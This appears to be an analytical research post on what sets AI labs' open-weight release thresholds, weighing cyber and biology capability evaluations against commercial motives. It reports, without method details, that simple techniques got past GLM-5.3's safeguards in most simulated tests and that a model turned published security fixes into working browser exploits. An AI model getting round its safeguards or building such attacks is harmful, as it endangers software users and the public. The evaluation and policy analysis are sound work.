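- **A different standard:** OpenAI based the Critical rating partly on experts' work with Astra, which found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. An open model could match Astra's index score and still be unable to do this.

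Trends in the lag are a poor guide too. Mozilla estimates that the length of the tasks open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended a similar trend in June and forecast that the lag on one index would reach zero on 3 December 2026. But on that day, Raschka found the best open model 93 days behind on a related index. Dborin had doubted this forecast because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed at just under five months.

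Faster progress in closed models wouldn't necessarily delay the release of an open model that matches Astra. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch's general index, above what the earlier trend predicted. Open models may now be further behind the best closed model, but they are no further behind Astra.

### Do general scores predict danger?

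Kimi K3 was close to the best closed models on general benchmarks when Moonshot released it in July 2026, but it was much worse at cyberattacks. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it on 41 flaws in the software that runs web programs in Chrome. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice, the most serious outcome, while the strongest closed models did so on an average of 20 flaws.

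On the 32-step network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 still completed the attack once in ten attempts, so it could already attack a small, weakly defended network if someone gave it initial access.

The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3 mostly on Claude's answers about general knowledge, programming and agent tasks, which would have taught it little about hacking. Whatever the reason, a lab can build a model that is strong in most areas and fairly weak at hacking.

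A model can also be better at cyberattacks than its overall capability suggests. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, from December 2025, but about as good at cyberattacks as Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. GLM-5.3 then became the best open model for cyberattacks, even though it has 320 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as Kimi K3.

OpenAI's gpt-oss was also better at hacking than its general scores suggested. CAISI later compared it with other models on two security tests and one programming test:

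| Test | gpt-oss | DeepSeek R1-0528 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security) | 49.5 | 35.5 | 40.0 | 73.5 |
| CVE-Bench (security) | 42.2 | 36.0 | 50.5 | 65.6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | 42.6 | 44.6 | 56.2 | 63.0 |

DeepSeek R1-0528 was already free to download when OpenAI released gpt-oss. DeepSeek's model was slightly better at programming and scored slightly higher on Epoch's general index, but gpt-oss clearly beat it on both security tests in CAISI's comparison. This somewhat weakens OpenAI's argument that gpt-oss added little to the danger from existing open models. However, the comparison doesn't include Alibaba's Qwen3, which may have been just as good at hacking.

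Tests on real software come closer to measuring danger. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to Firefox users. The model identified the flaws that the fixes repaired and built working attacks on six recent versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Software companies can respond by sending out fixes sooner.

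### A laboratory trial with novices

In biology, a model can score well on written questions without helping anyone do the practical work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models help with practical work, using 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

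The participants' tasks modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three main tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus that laboratories commonly use to carry genes. Nobody taught them how to do these tasks or which materials to choose. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), and they did so about six days sooner. But the models often gave the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

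This doesn't show that AI gave no help. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people in either group finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People in the AI group were more likely to reach 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Combining the results from all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

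The trial helps in judging gpt-oss because the AI group could use o3 and o4-mini, the models closest to it in ability, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. If those models gave novices only modest help, gpt-oss probably would too. The result therefore supports OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss, although OpenAI couldn't have known it at the time. To reach OpenAI's High threshold, a model must give novices "meaningful" help, and it is unclear whether a 1.4-fold improvement would count.

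The trial is less useful for judging later models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate, because models are improving and people are getting better at using them. They also supplied a fully equipped laboratory and split the work into separate tasks, so the trial couldn't show whether someone could do the whole project alone.

Novices gained much more from AI on biology problems they could solve at a computer than they did in the laboratory trial. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks (2026)* found that access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, but made no clear difference to long written answers about virology. A model may therefore help most with planning and analysis, and least with the practical work that stopped most people in the laboratory trial.

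There seems to be no comparable laboratory trial of a recent open model. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as a closed model released months after the earlier trial ended. It also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models' safeguards did. It is unknown how much a novice could achieve with GLM-5.2 in a laboratory.

### Does danger set the threshold?

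Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3 is the clearest case of danger affecting an open release. On 14 August 2026 the company announced that it would delay the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Meanwhile, it gave selected security partners controlled access. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai also screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained it to refuse malicious tasks.

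Z.ai then published the weights under the permissive MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but AISI and CAISI also found that the previous GLM model's safeguards did little to stop cyberattack tasks. Z.ai delayed the release by two weeks because of the danger, but still published the model.

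Danger also can't explain why labs keep their old models closed. The original GPT-4, from March 2023, scores about 15 points below gpt-oss on Epoch's general index, yet OpenAI doesn't appear to have published GPT-4's weights. Lost sales don't explain it well either, since customers can already download a much better model for free. OpenAI may want to keep design details secret, or it may not think a release is worth the work.

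### Does commerce set it?

Meta's record fits the commercial explanation best. The company published a version of Muse Spark only after free rival models had overtaken it, and kept the stronger Muse Wonder for paying customers.

But a company thinking only about sales would have had little reason to give the open model extra safety training, except to avoid bad publicity. The first Muse Spark's high risk rating also gave Meta a safety reason to wait.

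OpenAI has accepted commercial costs for safety with its closed models. It paused some frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and it delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen safeguards. A company willing to do that would probably also hold back an open model it considered dangerous. But this evidence is indirect, because OpenAI could still earn money from Astra after the delay.

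### Did the two agree in 2025 and then separate?

Neither safety nor commercial concerns gave OpenAI much reason to withhold gpt-oss in August 2025. OpenAI's tests put the model below the High capability threshold in its Preparedness Framework. It also scored below the best rival open-weight model on Epoch's index, so it threatened few sales. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell from this release whether safety or commercial concerns set OpenAI's release threshold.

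In cybersecurity, the release threshold seems to have stopped following dangerous capability around June 2026. OpenAI first deployed a model it treated as High for cyberattacks in February, the month it released GPT-5.3-Codex. In June, Z.ai published GLM-5.2, which AISI found about as good as GPT-5.3-Codex on short hacking tasks. An open model that matches the best free one at hacking would now probably rate High by OpenAI's standards. OpenAI could publish such a model without losing many sales, but it couldn't keep the model's safeguards in place.

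This could help explain why OpenAI hasn't replaced gpt-oss. A new model good enough to interest developers might no longer be safely below High, and so might be too dangerous to publish. But concern about cyberattacks doesn't explain why OpenAI published no stronger successor between August 2025 and June 2026, when it could have released one that was still below High. OpenAI probably saw too little benefit in a stronger open model, and the danger has since given it another reason to wait.

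Muse Spark Open may be a case where commercial interest favored release but dangerous capability weighed against it. Meta had little to lose commercially by publishing it, because a better free model was already available. If an attacker could retrain it to restore the abilities that earned the first Muse Spark its high rating, Meta's commercial position decided the release.

Commercial interests explain when these companies release open weights, and which models they keep to sell, better than danger does. Danger seems to set an upper limit on what they release, which hardly mattered for gpt-oss but matters much more now that free models can build working cyberattacks. The evidence is thin and comes mostly from one OpenAI release and one Meta policy change.

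The arrival of an open model as good as Astra would provide another test, because OpenAI could then publish a model at the Critical level without losing many sales. Publishing one would be strong evidence that danger doesn't set OpenAI's threshold. If OpenAI kept it closed, that would prove less, because the company might just see no benefit in publishing. A better sign that danger sets the threshold would be an open model that beats every free rival at ordinary work but is deliberately poor at hacking and biology. Its developer would lose sales by releasing it but would add little to what attackers can do. Kimi K3's uneven results suggest that a lab could build such a model.
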